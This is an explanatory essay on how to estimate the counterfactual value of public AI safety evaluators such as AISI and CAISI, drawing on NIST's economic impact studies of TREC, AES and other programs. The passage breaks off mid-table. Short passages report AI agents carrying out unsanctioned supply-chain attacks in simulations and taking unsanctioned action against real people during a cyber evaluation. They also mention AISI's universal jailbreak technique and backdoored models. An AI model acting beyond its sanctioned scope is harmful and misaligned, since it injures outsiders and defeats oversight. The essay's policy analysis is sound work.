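# How to estimate the counterfactual value of public AI safety evaluation

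## What is public AI safety evaluation, and what is its counterfactual value?

Public AI safety evaluation tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, dangerous behavior or weak safeguards. Governments or charitable donors fund it to serve the public. The best-known public evaluators are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, and METR, a California nonprofit funded by donations. Both government bodies began in 2023 under the name "AI Safety Institute".

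The counterfactual value of public AI safety evaluation is the difference between how the world goes with it and how the world would have gone without it, counting what companies and other testers would have done instead. People who set budgets need some idea of that difference, but so far they have little evidence for estimating it. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to write CAISI into law, proposed raising its authorized funding from $20 million to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the proposal. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he conceded nobody could yet know how much the center needs.

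### What public evaluators do

A capability test measures what a model (the trained program behind a chatbot or an AI agent) can do when given a harmful task. In cybersecurity, testers build a practice network, tell the model to break in, and record how far through the attack it gets. In 2026, AISI ran such tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and, jointly with CAISI, on the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American models. A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model hold up against someone trying to get past them. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to drop its restrictions across many requests. It worked against the best-defended systems. AISI also looks for harm that no user asked for. In September 2026, it found that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra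 carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models did.

Much of the remaining work is publication and advice. AISI publicly released Inspect, its testing software, in April 2024 and has since added other free tools. It also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use AI, and advises developers on technical practice. CAISI has a similar range of duties under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger budget for the center, sorts those duties into four groups: bringing technical experts into government, developing tests and standards, tracking AI progress and running the tests, and passing the findings on. IFP wants CAISI to answer specific questions, such as whether a foreign model contains a backdoor that makes it unsafe for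 use in a power plant or a bank.

### Legal powers

British and American evaluators test models largely at the invitation of the companies that make them. AISI, which is part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the British government, gets early access through agreements with the companies. In May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked in Parliament whether it was time to review this voluntary approach, in an exchange published by the transcript site Westminster Brief. AISI already had good access by international standards at the time. A month later, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organizations to have had both Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

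In June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary scheme for early government access. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), if a model crosses the classified threshold, officials ask its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first release to "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, and the Federation objects that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

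Observers disagree about how voluntary this is in practice. The White House finalized the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the text had not been published. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further on paper, empowering the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models itself and to fine companies that refuse it access.

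The companies that invite outside evaluators may well be the ones that already test most carefully. If so, access by invitation leads evaluators to spend their time where it adds the least counterfactual value.

### What the evaluators cost

AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, a technical staff of more than 100, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. On October 24, 2026, the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The annual increase depends on how long the money has to last. Spread over three years, it would raise AISI's annual funding from £66 million to roughly £106 million.

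CAISI runs on much less, with an operating budget for fiscal 2026 that IFP puts at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million of that, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that covers two years. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for $27 million. Obernolte's bill, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously, would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, but the money would still have to come from an appropriations act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* allots $1.1 billion to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. Congress had still not settled the year's funding in the late fall, and the stopgap law that keeps agencies open expires on December 11, 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails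 and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026). The $15 million for fiscal 2026 is therefore the latest firm figure.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic tests and $84 million a year to do all its tasks under the Action Plan. The $84 million includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running the tests. Each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year in total. IFP listed the tasks, estimated the staff needed for each, and compared the totals with those of bodies such as AISI. This is a sensible way to estimate what the tasks would cost, but it doesn't measure their value. IFP calls the $84 million "an exceptional return on investment", but supports this by comparing it with the similar cost of a single F-35 fighter jet rather than with the value of the tasks.

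### Two worlds, one of them unobserved

To speak of a return, one has to compare two worlds. Write W₁ for the state of the world with the program, in money terms, and W₀ for its state without the program. The counterfactual value is

V = W₁ − W₀

and the trouble is that only W₁ ever happens. W₀ has to come from an argument of some kind: a comparison with similar places that had no program, a trend from before it began, or somebody's judgment.

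V can differ greatly from the numbers an evaluator is likely to put in its annual review, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million in a year, publishes 12 reports, and finds 20 flaws in safeguards, all of which the companies fix before release. Each fix spares the public $2 million in expected harm (the size of the harm times its probability). The 12 reports are the evaluator's output, and it could have published 12 even if nobody had fixed anything. The gross benefit is 20 × $2 million = $40 million. Without the evaluator, the companies would have assigned more of their own staff to testing and found 12 of the 20 flaws before release, and a nonprofit would have found three more. Five flaws would have remained at release, so the counterfactual value is 5 × $2 million = $10 million, which is a quarter of the gross benefit and equal to the evaluator's budget.

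The other 15 flaws are examples of what economists call displacement, because public work replaced work that a company or another tester would have done anyway. Displaced work still saves the companies their testers' wages, and a full account would add that saving to the $10 million. Some flaws would also have been found without the evaluator, but later. If a company would have caught a flaw three months after release, the evaluator's contribution is preventing the harm it would have caused in those three months.

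Attribution means deciding what share of an improvement a program caused. In the example, the right share is five in twenty, but the evaluator can directly see only the twenty, not the fifteen that would have happened without the program. Attribution is harder when several parties are all necessary. If an evaluator finds a flaw that nobody else would have found, and an engineer at the company repairs it, removing either person would leave the flaw in place. Each can truthfully claim the full $2 million, so a government that added up these claims across all its programs would count the same benefit several times.

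### Why companies may test too little

W₀ depends heavily on how much testing companies would do if left alone, and by a standard economic argument they would do too little. Suppose a test for help with biological weapons costs $5 million and lowers expected harm by $20 million. If the company would bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest, the test is worth $2 million to the company, which therefore has a financial reason to skip it. The gap between the total harm and the company's share should be widest for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

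Test methods and findings have a related problem. Another user of Inspect costs AISI almost nothing, and once the software is free to download, nobody can charge for it. Economists call such things public goods. If a new method costs $5 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of ten companies, it is worth developing, but no company will do so alone, and each would prefer that another went first. Rivalry adds to the problem because companies keep secret much of what they know about their most advanced models. IFP bases its case for CAISI on this point, calling for a team that can "produce answers the market won't". Government also has relevant expertise, and IFP expects CAISI to build its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with agencies that already know those weapons.

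The argument has limits because AI companies already test their models, partly out of fear of scandal and liability. IFP itself assigns few staff to measuring general capabilities because it believes industry already does this well. Donors also fill part of the gap, for example by funding METR. The case for state funding is therefore strongest for tests where the harm would fall on outsiders or the knowledge is useful to everyone. Where companies have their own reasons to test, public money will mostly displace private money.

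### Benefits, costs and time

Suppose an analyst has somehow estimated V for each year of a program. Benefit-cost analysis then needs only a few further ideas. Discounting converts future money into today's money, on the reasoning that a dollar now can earn interest and is worth more than a dollar later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit of $10 million ten years from now counts as $7.4 million today; at 7 percent, it counts as $5.1 million. The net present value is the sum of discounted benefits minus discounted costs,

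NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t and r is the discount rate. The benefit-cost ratio divides discounted benefits by discounted costs. A program is worth having if the NPV is above zero or, which comes to the same thing, if the ratio is above one.

The two measures can rank programs differently. Suppose a $15 million version of CAISI produced $45 million in benefits and an $84 million version produced $168 million (both benefit figures are made up). The small version has the higher ratio, 3 against 2, but the large one has the higher NPV, $84 million against $30 million. A legislature that already funds the small version needs to estimate the return on additional spending, because the average return on existing spending is a poor guide to it. In this example, an extra $69 million would produce an extra $123 million in benefits, a ratio of about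 1.8.

The cost term, Cₜ, includes more than AISI's budget. The computing capacity reserved for AISI could be used for other research, and company engineers spend time helping outside testers. Tests can also cause harm. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation, and any resulting harm belongs in Cₜ. However, some of the budget pays for other work, such as grants for research on making AI systems behave as intended, so dividing the benefits of testing by AISI's total funding would make testing look worse than it is.

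### The quiet year

This arithmetic helps little until someone can estimate the benefits, which is unusually hard for safety evaluation. Evaluators can list the flaws that get fixed, but the main reason to pay for this work is the hope that it lowers the chance of a disaster, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. A prevented disaster leaves no record, and because disasters are rare, a year without one would most likely follow even a useless program.

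A year without a disaster is only weak evidence that a safety program works. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year, and that a working program would halve it while a useless one would leave it unchanged. The chance of a quiet year is then 99.5 percent if the program works and 99 percent if it does not. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should be 50.1 percent confident that the program works after one quiet year, and 51.3 percent confident after ten. Reaching 95 percent would take more than 580 quiet years. The program and the danger would also have to stay the same throughout, but AI models change within months.

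Comparing countries with and without a public evaluator does little to show the evaluator's effect, because the countries without one don't serve as a control group like the one in a medical trial. The same few companies sell their models all over the world, and AISI gives away its tools and many of its findings. If its work makes a model safer, people in countries with no evaluator are safer too, and comparing them with people in Britain would show no difference.

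Failures get noticed, unlike successes. Westminster Brief records that when Dodds put her question to Parliament, she cited the failure of AISI's pre-release analysis of models to stop Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from producing more than three million sexualized images. The images are a real harm and a fair reason to ask what the testing covers. But they don't measure AISI's value any more than a year without incidents does, because nobody observed how many harmful outputs Grok and its rivals would have produced without AISI.

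## How do retrospective studies value standards and measurement programs?

The most developed method for estimating what a public testing program was worth comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. NIST calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials and develops test methods for industry. Its economists call these infratechnology, meaning shared technical tools that many firms use and no firm can fully charge for. Since the 1990s, NIST has paid economists to estimate what particular programs had been worth. Link and Scott (2012), in *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis*, reviewed 17 of these studies, whose benefit-cost ratios run from 3 to more than 5,000.

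The method developed through practice. Tassey (2003), NIST's senior economist, wrote in *Methods for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Government R&D* that there was still no generally accepted approach to valuing government research, and that a single manual might never be possible. By then, NIST had carried out 30 retrospective studies of its laboratory programs in about ten years. The studies vary widely in scope, but most follow the same steps.

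### From supply chain to rate of return

The analyst begins by mapping who uses the program's output, directly or through another product. Link and Scott describe a typical supply chain with four tiers. In fiber optics, NIST's calibration services help the makers of measuring instruments. Component manufacturers use the instruments, telecommunications firms build systems from the components, and the public uses the systems. Every tier can benefit in principle, but most of the 17 studies could quantify the benefits for only one or a few tiers, usually the ones in direct contact with NIST.

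Next, the analyst asks users what they would have done without the program. Some would have paid a foreign national laboratory or a commercial consultant. Others would have bought extra equipment, argued more often with customers about whose measurement was right, or accepted less accurate results. The program's benefit is the sum of the costs that users avoided. If the substitute would have been worse than what the program provided, the analyst adds the value of the lost quality.

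The remaining steps are arithmetic. Suppose ten instrument makers each report avoiding $100,000 a year in costs, for a total of $1 million. The ten account for 40 percent of the industry's sales, so the analyst divides by 0.4 and estimates $2.5 million a year for the whole industry. The program cost $5 million at the start, and its benefits arrive at the end of each of the next five years. Discounted at 7 percent, the rate the US budget office prescribed for public investments, those benefits are worth $10.25 million. The benefit-cost ratio is about 2, and the net present value is $5.25 million.

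NIST's studies also report an internal rate of return. This is the discount rate i at which the project would exactly break even:

Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + i)ᵗ = 0

In the example, i is about 41 percent. The program was worthwhile if that is more than the money could have earned elsewhere.

The division by 0.4 is the least reliable step in this example, because it assumes that firms outside the survey benefited as much, for their size, as firms in it. Firms that answer a survey about a NIST program are probably the ones that use it most. The samples are also often tiny. A study of NIST's work on radioactive drugs had seven respondents, although these were all the American manufacturers in the program. None of the 17 studies gives a confidence interval. Link and Scott warn against comparing the ratios of different programs, since one study may cover three tiers of a supply chain and another only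 one.

### Three approaches and the questions they answer

A ratio means little until one knows what the analyst assumed would have happened without the program. Link and Scott distinguish three approaches.

The traditional approach goes back to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1958 estimated the return on research into hybrid corn. He compared a world with hybrid corn to one with the old kind, and counted the whole gain as the benefit. This approach shows whether an innovation was worth what society spent on it, but it assumes that nobody else would have developed the innovation.

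Link and Scott call their alternative the counterfactual approach. They use it to judge whether the public program was a more efficient way to get the technology than private investment would have been. They argue that if seed companies would have developed hybrid corn anyway, the government's program should get credit only for the research costs it saved the companies.

The two approaches give very different results for the hypothetical evaluator from the previous section, which spent $10 million and found 20 flaws with $40 million in expected harm. The traditional approach gives it a benefit-cost ratio of 4. But others would have found 15 of those flaws. Suppose their extra testing would have cost $6 million. The counterfactual approach counts the $6 million they saved plus the $10 million in expected harm from the five flaws they would have missed, so the benefit is $16 million and the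 ratio is 1.6.

Link and Scott found that most of the 17 studies dealt with a mixed case of this kind, in which industry would have replaced part of what NIST did. If nobody would have tried to replace it, the counterfactual approach gives the same answer as the traditional one. If companies would have replaced the evaluator's work completely, finding all 20 flaws for $12 million, the evaluator's ratio is 1.2. That ratio shows that the evaluator did the work for less money than the companies would have, but not that the work was worth doing, because it doesn't include the value of finding the flaws.

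The third approach, spillover analysis, is for research that private firms carry out with public money. It estimates the share of the gains that the firm expects to capture. In the previous section's example of a biological weapons test, the company would capture $2 million of a $20 million gain, a gap that can justify a subsidy. This approach would suit a government that paid AI companies or private testers to run safety tests. The counterfactual approach is a better fit for a body like AISI, which does much of its testing itself.

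All three count costs to society and not just to the public budget. In NIST's case, this includes what companies spent on taking part.

### When to ask, and what to write down

Much of Link and Scott's advice concerns the information these calculations need, which may be unavailable if a study is done too early or too late. One of the 17 studies was meant to value calibration data for a new international standard on thermocouples, which are electronic temperature sensors, but industry was content with the old standard and had not yet switched. By the time economists studied NIST's cholesterol standards, which help medical laboratories get accurate results, the people who could have described the early years had moved on or forgotten the details.

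Link and Scott's remedy is to collect the data as events happen. They want project managers to keep contacts at every tier of the supply chain, tell them in advance what information a later study will need, and ask for it regularly. They also want NIST to confirm that industry is investing too little before it starts a project. They drew this lesson from a study of NIST's work on superfilling, a chipmaking technique. That work had saved industry only a fairly small amount in research costs.

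An earlier failure supports the advice on data. A 1996 law required US agencies to use technical standards written by industry bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own. NIST asked RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, to start measuring what agencies had gained from this. White (2004), in *Measuring Benefits from the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act*, reports that RTI prepared three sets of interview questions but found agency support to test only one. The agencies did not routinely collect the necessary data, and White concluded that an analysis based on what they had would be "incomplete and perhaps misleading". He thought a proper study might be possible in three to five years if NIST began asking agencies for simple figures, such as staff time spent writing and maintaining standards.

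The equivalent for AI evaluators would be a record, made at the time of each test, of what the company had already found, what it planned to test anyway and what it did with the result. Such records take little effort to make but are very hard to reconstruct later. The period when a retrospective study is neither too early nor too late is also likely to be much shorter than it was for thermocouples, since a company may replace a model within months of its evaluation.

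### A public program that tested search systems

In 1992, NIST began the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a program much like today's AI evaluations. Researchers who built search systems had no good way to compare them, because each group had its own way of scoring and tested on small collections of documents. The largest collection in common use held about 12,000. TREC gave every group the same collection of about 750,000 documents, the same queries, and human judgments of which documents were relevant to each query. The groups ran their systems on this material and met once a year to compare results, including failures. Later rounds covered spam, video and legal documents.

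NIST hired RTI to value the program from 1991 to 2009. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, put the cost of running it at $29.0 million in 2009 dollars. NIST paid $11.2 million of this and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid $5.9 million. Other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the CIA, paid $10.1 million, and organizations outside government bore the remaining $1.9 million. Participants spent about another $1 million on fees and travel. (At one point the text of the study gives $41.7 million as the cost of running TREC, but the yearly figures add up to $29.0 million, and the results rest on these.)

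Rowe and colleagues assumed that without NIST, no program like TREC would have existed at any time up to 2009. They had some grounds for this, because nobody was publicly discussing anything similar in the early 1990s. But their interviews suggested that another government agency, American or foreign, might eventually have started one, and the assumption becomes less plausible the longer the period it covers.

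The study's yearly figures let us check how much this matters. If, without TREC, another body had started an equally good program in 2000 at the same cost, TREC's only benefit from that year on would have been to save that body the expense. The higher of the study's benefit-cost ratios would then fall from 5.07 to about 3.1. TREC would still look like a good investment, but about two-fifths of the measured return depends on the assumption that no other body would have started such a program in 2000.

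RTI first planned to survey researchers with the usual question about avoided costs, but found in early interviews that they couldn't answer it. Many, especially in companies, said that without TREC they would have done different research rather than the same research at greater expense. RTI therefore switched to contingent valuation, a technique from environmental economics that asks people directly how much something is worth to them.

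Respondents saw a sum of money and had to say whether TREC had contributed at least that much value to their organization's research. If they said yes, the survey showed a higher sum, and if they said no, a lower one. The starting sum depended on the size of the organization's research staff and the number of years it had used TREC:

starting sum = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is a membership fee for a body that supplies research data, set at $200,000 for companies and $20,000 for universities. N is the number of search researchers in the organization, and R is the share whose work the respondent knew about. V is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000. P started at 50 percent and moved up or down with each answer, and X is the number of years of use. For a company that had ten search researchers and had used TREC for ten years, a respondent who knew about all ten researchers' work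 would first have been asked whether TREC had contributed at least $9.3 million. The sum would have risen to $12.2 million after a yes or dropped to $5.7 million after a no.

People who are unsure of a value tend to answer close to the first number they see. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this starting-point bias and say they could not control for it. They chose the method anyway because better ones need larger samples. The bias is a serious weakness here because the formula produces large starting numbers for large companies, and most of the benefits come from those companies.

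RTI received 404 responses and used the 93 from people who said they worked for US organizations. Of these, 28 worked in companies and 61 in universities or academic laboratories. The companies accounted for an estimated 58 percent of relevant private research spending, and the universities for 47 percent of academic spending. Together the respondents reported $105 million in benefits over the period. Extrapolating to organizations that hadn't answered raised the total to $153 million. Discounted at 7 percent, the benefits were $53 million to $81 million and the costs were $16 million, for a benefit-cost ratio of 3.35 to 5.07.

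A few answers seem to account for much of the total. Thirteen people at American search and software companies valued their organization's past use of TREC at between $0.1 million and $27.6 million, with an average of $6.5 million. The highest answer equals about 30 percent of the $90 million that the private sector reported. The average among university respondents was $0.4 million. RTI recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and the field's main professional society, so it mostly reached people who already had some use for the program.

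RTI left out the benefit to people searching the web, although the survey also asked how much web search had improved. On average, respondents thought that search engines in 2009 could satisfy a request in about half the time needed in 1999, and they credited TREC with 32 percent of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues estimated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching the web over those years.

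They did not put a dollar value on the time saved, and were right not to. At just $1 an hour, that time would have added $3.15 billion, about 20 times all the other benefits together. The result would then have rested almost entirely on a guess by people in the field about how much credit its best-known program deserved. People faced with slower search engines would also have searched less. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who otherwise praised TREC, told RTI that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s because its document collections had not kept up with those of the search companies. That period covers most of the decade for which respondents gave TREC a third of the credit.

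### What carries over to AI safety tests

The NIST method can value the shared tools that public AI evaluators produce. Inspect, AISI's free testing software, is similar to a TREC test collection. Suppose 40 organizations use it, and each would otherwise have spent $150,000 a year building and maintaining its own. The avoided cost would be $6 million a year. AISI could survey users now, while they still remember what they had planned to build. Some users would probably have chosen another free tool, so their avoided cost would be close to zero.

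TREC also shows how a fixed test can track progress. One group of participants, whom Rowe and colleagues cite, tested each year's improved version of their system on the original 1992 test collection and found that its results on the main task got better by 20 to 25 percent a year. An AI evaluator could likewise try a fixed set of jailbreaks on every new model, though developers might learn to block only those attacks. Search researchers also worried about fitting their systems too closely to one collection, which is one reason they used several.

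Surveying users works poorly for safety tests because the users are not the main beneficiaries. A search company gains when its search engine improves and can roughly estimate what that is worth. An AI company asked to value the biological weapons test might truthfully answer $2 million, and the survey would miss the other $18 million. The people who would have been victims of an attack belong to the last tier of the supply chain, but they don't know that they would have been victims.

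There would also be far fewer people to ask. RTI had 93 usable responses, and its total still depended on a few of them. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and they have other business with the governments whose evaluators they would be rating. A company might praise the tests because it values its early relationship with AISI, or call them useless because it fears mandatory testing.

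A safety test meant to prevent a catastrophe has no measurable final outcome. Search time can be measured, so RTI could ask how much faster web searches had become and then debate TREC's share of the improvement. For the safety test, the size of the improvement is as uncertain as the test's share of it, so a survey-based estimate would be the product of two guesses.

### Comparing users with similar non-users

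Some economists avoid asking anybody for a valuation and look at how firms actually fared. In its simplest form, this means estimating the equation

P = b₀ + b₁E + controls + error

where P is some measure of a firm's performance, such as growth in its workforce, and E is 1 for firms that used the program and 0 for similar firms that did not. The non-users stand in for the world without the program, and b₁ is the estimated effect.

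Britain has applied this design to its National Measurement System, a group of six publicly funded laboratories that maintain the country's measurement standards. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) receives more than 80 percent of the funding. Nayak, Olakojo and King (2023), in *NMS Support for Innovation and Business Outcomes*, summarize a 2019 study by the consultancy Belmana of 175 businesses that the laboratories supported regularly between 2009 and 2015. The study found that the support added an average of 6.31 employees a year to each business. Over seven years, 4 percent of the supported firms closed, compared with 12 percent of the comparison group. Workers who moved to a supported firm earned £4,083 a year more.

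The laboratories' effect on firms' growth is hard to isolate because firms choose whether to use them. Large firms that do a lot of research are more likely to need precise measurements, and would probably have grown anyway. Belmana addressed this with propensity score matching. It estimated how likely each firm was to receive support, based on the firm's size, age, industry, location, research activity and past dealings with the laboratories. It then paired each supported firm with one or more unsupported firms that had been about equally likely to receive support. Where Belmana had data from before and after the support, it compared changes over time, which removes any fixed difference between the two groups.

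A newer study, *Impact of Innovation Support Delivered through the National Measurement Programme* (Olakojo, 2025), covers 2012 to 2021. Olakojo counts a firm as regularly supported if it worked with NPL or bought its services in at least five of the previous six years. He estimates that support raised employment growth by 3.0 percent and growth in fixed assets by 5.1 percent. Workers who moved to supported firms gained 7.1 percent in pay, about £60 a week. None of the supported firms closed during the period, while 14.8 percent of the comparison group did. Among firms whose own research spending was growing at a moderate rate, support increased that growth by 5.8 percent. Among firms where it was already growing fast, public support may have displaced some of the firm's own spending.

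The survival figures deserve some suspicion because a firm has to stay in business for at least five years to count as regularly supported. A firm that joined the supported group in 2018 cannot have closed in 2014, so counting its survival from 2012 builds part of the result into the definition. Olakojo also drew the comparison group partly from firms that had stopped dealing with NPL, and some may have stopped because business was going badly. He found close matches for only about 61 percent of the supported firms. Both British reports come from NPL itself, and Olakojo wrote his to provide evidence for a government spending review.

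Even a perfect match on size, age and industry does not account for factors the data do not record. For example, a firm about to launch a new product may hire staff and book laboratory time in the same month. The launch caused both, but b₁ includes the hiring in the laboratory's estimated effect.

The outcomes also differ somewhat from benefits. If a supported firm hires six more people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, the economy gains the difference between what they produce there and what they would have produced elsewhere, not six jobs. The extra £4,083 in pay is a better guide to that difference than the whole salary.

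This design would be hard to use on AI companies, which are few and very different from one another. Nearly all the leading ones have some contact with public evaluators, so there is no obvious group of non-users. Employment, pay and survival would also measure whether testing helped the companies, but the purpose of funding it is to protect everyone else. The design might work better for the many smaller firms that build products on AI models. A researcher could match firms that use AISI's free tools with similar firms that do not, and compare how quickly the two groups fix known security flaws.

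### Standards and the growth of whole economies

Studies of whole economies go furthest from the individual program. They start from a production function, which relates a country's output to its labor, its capital and its technical knowledge, and add the number of technical standards in force. A common form is

ln(Q/L) = a + b ln(K/L) + c ln S + d ln T + error

where Q is output, L is labor, K is capital, S is the stock of standards and T is some measure of technical knowledge, such as the number of patents. The coefficient c is the percentage by which output per worker rises when the stock of standards grows by 1 percent. If c is 0.1 and the stock grows by 5 percent a year, standards account for half a percentage point of productivity growth a year.

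Knut Blind, Andre Jungmittag and Axel Mangelsdorf, in *The Economic Benefits of Standardization* (2011), estimated that standards benefited Germany by about €17 billion a year from 2002 to 2006. The British Department of Trade and Industry's *The Empirical Economics of Standards* (2005) attributed about 13 percent of Britain's labor productivity growth between 1948 and 2002 to standards. *The Economic Contribution of Standards to the UK Economy* (2015), by the Centre for Economics and Business Research, put the share at 37 percent for 1921 to 2013. National standards bodies published the German study and commissioned the later British one.

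Changing the period and the model almost tripled the British estimate, which suggests that the method is not very precise. The main reason is that growth also produces standards. When an industry expands, more firms have to make their products fit together, more buyers want proof of quality, and companies can afford to send engineers to standards committees. Firms often write the standards for a new product before it reaches the market because they expect it to sell, so standards can come before growth without causing it.

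New technology can also drive both. Electronics raised productivity and created a need for thousands of standards on plugs, signals and components. The equation has a term for technical knowledge, but patents are a crude measure of it, and c may include the effect of whatever they miss. Almost any two quantities that rise steadily for decades will also be closely correlated. Economists have statistical tests for whether two series really move together in the long run, but passing them does not show which one is the cause.

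Judging a particular program from c is also hard because c is an average over thousands of very different documents. A minor revision of a rule for screw threads counts the same in the stock of standards as the standard that made mobile phones work across borders. Link and Scott observe that analysts have generally used productivity models to argue for future research support, not to measure what one program achieved.

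A similar regression for AI safety, using the number of published evaluations instead of the stock of standards, would have all of these problems and far less data. Since government evaluators began work in 2023, models have become much more capable, many more people have started using them, and both evaluations and incidents have become more common. A regression on those few years might well find that evaluations are correlated with harm, simply because the growth of AI has increased both.

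## Where do these studies overstate value, and where do they miss it?

In a table that the agency has since updated, NIST (2009) lists 16 studies of its laboratory programs from 2000 to 2011, with an average benefit-cost ratio of 47. NIST says it chose the projects because they seemed to have affected industry, not at random, but it still calls the studies "a legitimate indicator" of its impact.

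The average ratio in the table is far above the median of 8.5, so it doesn't describe a typical program. Five studies with ratios above 100 account for 89 percent of the sum of the ratios, and the other eleven average 7.5. Role-based access control, a way of giving employees access to computer files according to their jobs, appears twice, with a ratio of 109 in a 2002 forecast and 249 in a 2010 follow-up. Leaving out that program lowers the average to 28.5.

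Averaging ratios also gives a cheap program as much weight as an expensive one. If one program costs $1 million and returns $249 million, and another costs $100 million and returns $500 million, their average ratio is 127, but together they return about $7.40 per dollar.

The highest benefit-cost ratios can be fragile because they come from dividing by a very small cost. O'Connor and Loomis (2010), in *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, put NIST's spending on that program at $2.6 million. They left out NIST's spending after 2000, which was small and which NIST had not tracked closely. Adding $1 million in present-value costs would lower the ratio from 249 to about 192 but would hardly change the net present value of $835 million.

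### Studying the successes

Studies that select only apparently successful projects can overstate a whole agency's average return. Suppose NIST ran 100 projects at $1 million each, and economists studied the ten most promising and found an average benefit-cost ratio of 47. Those ten would have produced $470 million in benefits. If the other 90 produced nothing, the ratio for all 100 would be 4.7.

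The correction is to divide the benefits of the studied projects by the cost of every project. NIST did this for its Advanced Technology Program (ATP), which shared the cost of risky research with companies. According to NIST's *Toward a Standard Benefit-Cost Methodology for Publicly Funded Science and Technology Programs*, ATP's economists picked projects that they already believed to be successful. The benefits of those few projects were often more than ten times the cost of the entire program to date. The economists treated this ratio as a rough minimum for the program because they assumed that the unstudied projects had also produced some benefits.

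The figure is a minimum only if the estimates for the studied projects are right, and NIST concedes that some assumptions about the future proved too optimistic. Such errors are more likely when economists choose the projects that look most successful. Some of those projects did succeed, but others will look successful only because early reports about them were too hopeful.

### Trusting users to know the alternative

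Nobody can check what users say about a world without the program, and even estimates about the real world can be shaky. Role-based access control saves money partly by shortening the time new employees wait for access to the files they need. The 2002 forecast assumed that waiting employees were 85 percent as productive as usual. Eight years later, O'Connor and Loomis found a figure of 58 percent in their own survey, which nearly triples the estimated loss from each hour of waiting. They suggest that jobs had come to depend more on computers, and they may be right. But with the older figure, their estimate of the net benefits from 1994 to 2009 would have been about a fifth lower.

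Users may also have a reason to exaggerate. Some companies told ATP's economists that they would have done little or nothing without the program's money, and NIST reports that several studies gave ATP full credit based on such interviews. A company that hopes for another grant is unlikely to say that it would have gone ahead anyway. Counting how many rejected applicants did the research without a grant would be more informative.

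### From 13 organizations to a whole industry

The largest estimate in these studies comes from extrapolation. In 1997, NIST invited cryptographers around the world to propose a replacement for its Data Encryption Standard, a cipher whose keys were by then short enough for attackers to find by trial and error. Cryptographers in companies, universities and government then tried to break the 15 candidates it received. In 2000, NIST chose a Belgian design, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST's program also includes tests of whether commercial products use the cipher correctly.

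Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, asked organizations that make or use encryption products what costs AES had spared them, such as extra computing time, data breaches and making different ciphers work together. Of the 169 responses, 74 contained enough figures to calculate a benefit. The benefits to those 74 organizations alone were 29 times what NIST had spent.

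Leech and colleagues included the other 95 respondents by using a statistical model to predict each organization's benefit from its industry and type, such as user or manufacturer. This raised the ratio to 70. About 59 percent of the new total is attributed to respondents who had not given usable figures. The model explains only 38 percent of the variation among the 74 who had, and many of its effects are not statistically significant.

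The last step was to extrapolate to seven sectors of the American economy. For each sector, Leech and colleagues divided the respondents' benefits by their organizations' share of the sector's jobs. The total came to $250.6 billion, against costs of $126.8 million, for a ratio of 1,976. (Both sums are in 2017 dollars and include 7 percent annual interest on earlier years.)

| Sector | Respondents | Their share of the sector's jobs | Their benefits ($ million) | Estimate for the sector ($ billion) |
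|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 45 | 14.4% | 907 | 6.3 |
| Information | 47 | 58.0% | 1,090 | 1.9 |
| Finance and insurance | 42 | 9.3% | 2,690 | 29.0 |
| Professional and technical services | 41 | 4.5% | 2,030 | 45.6 |
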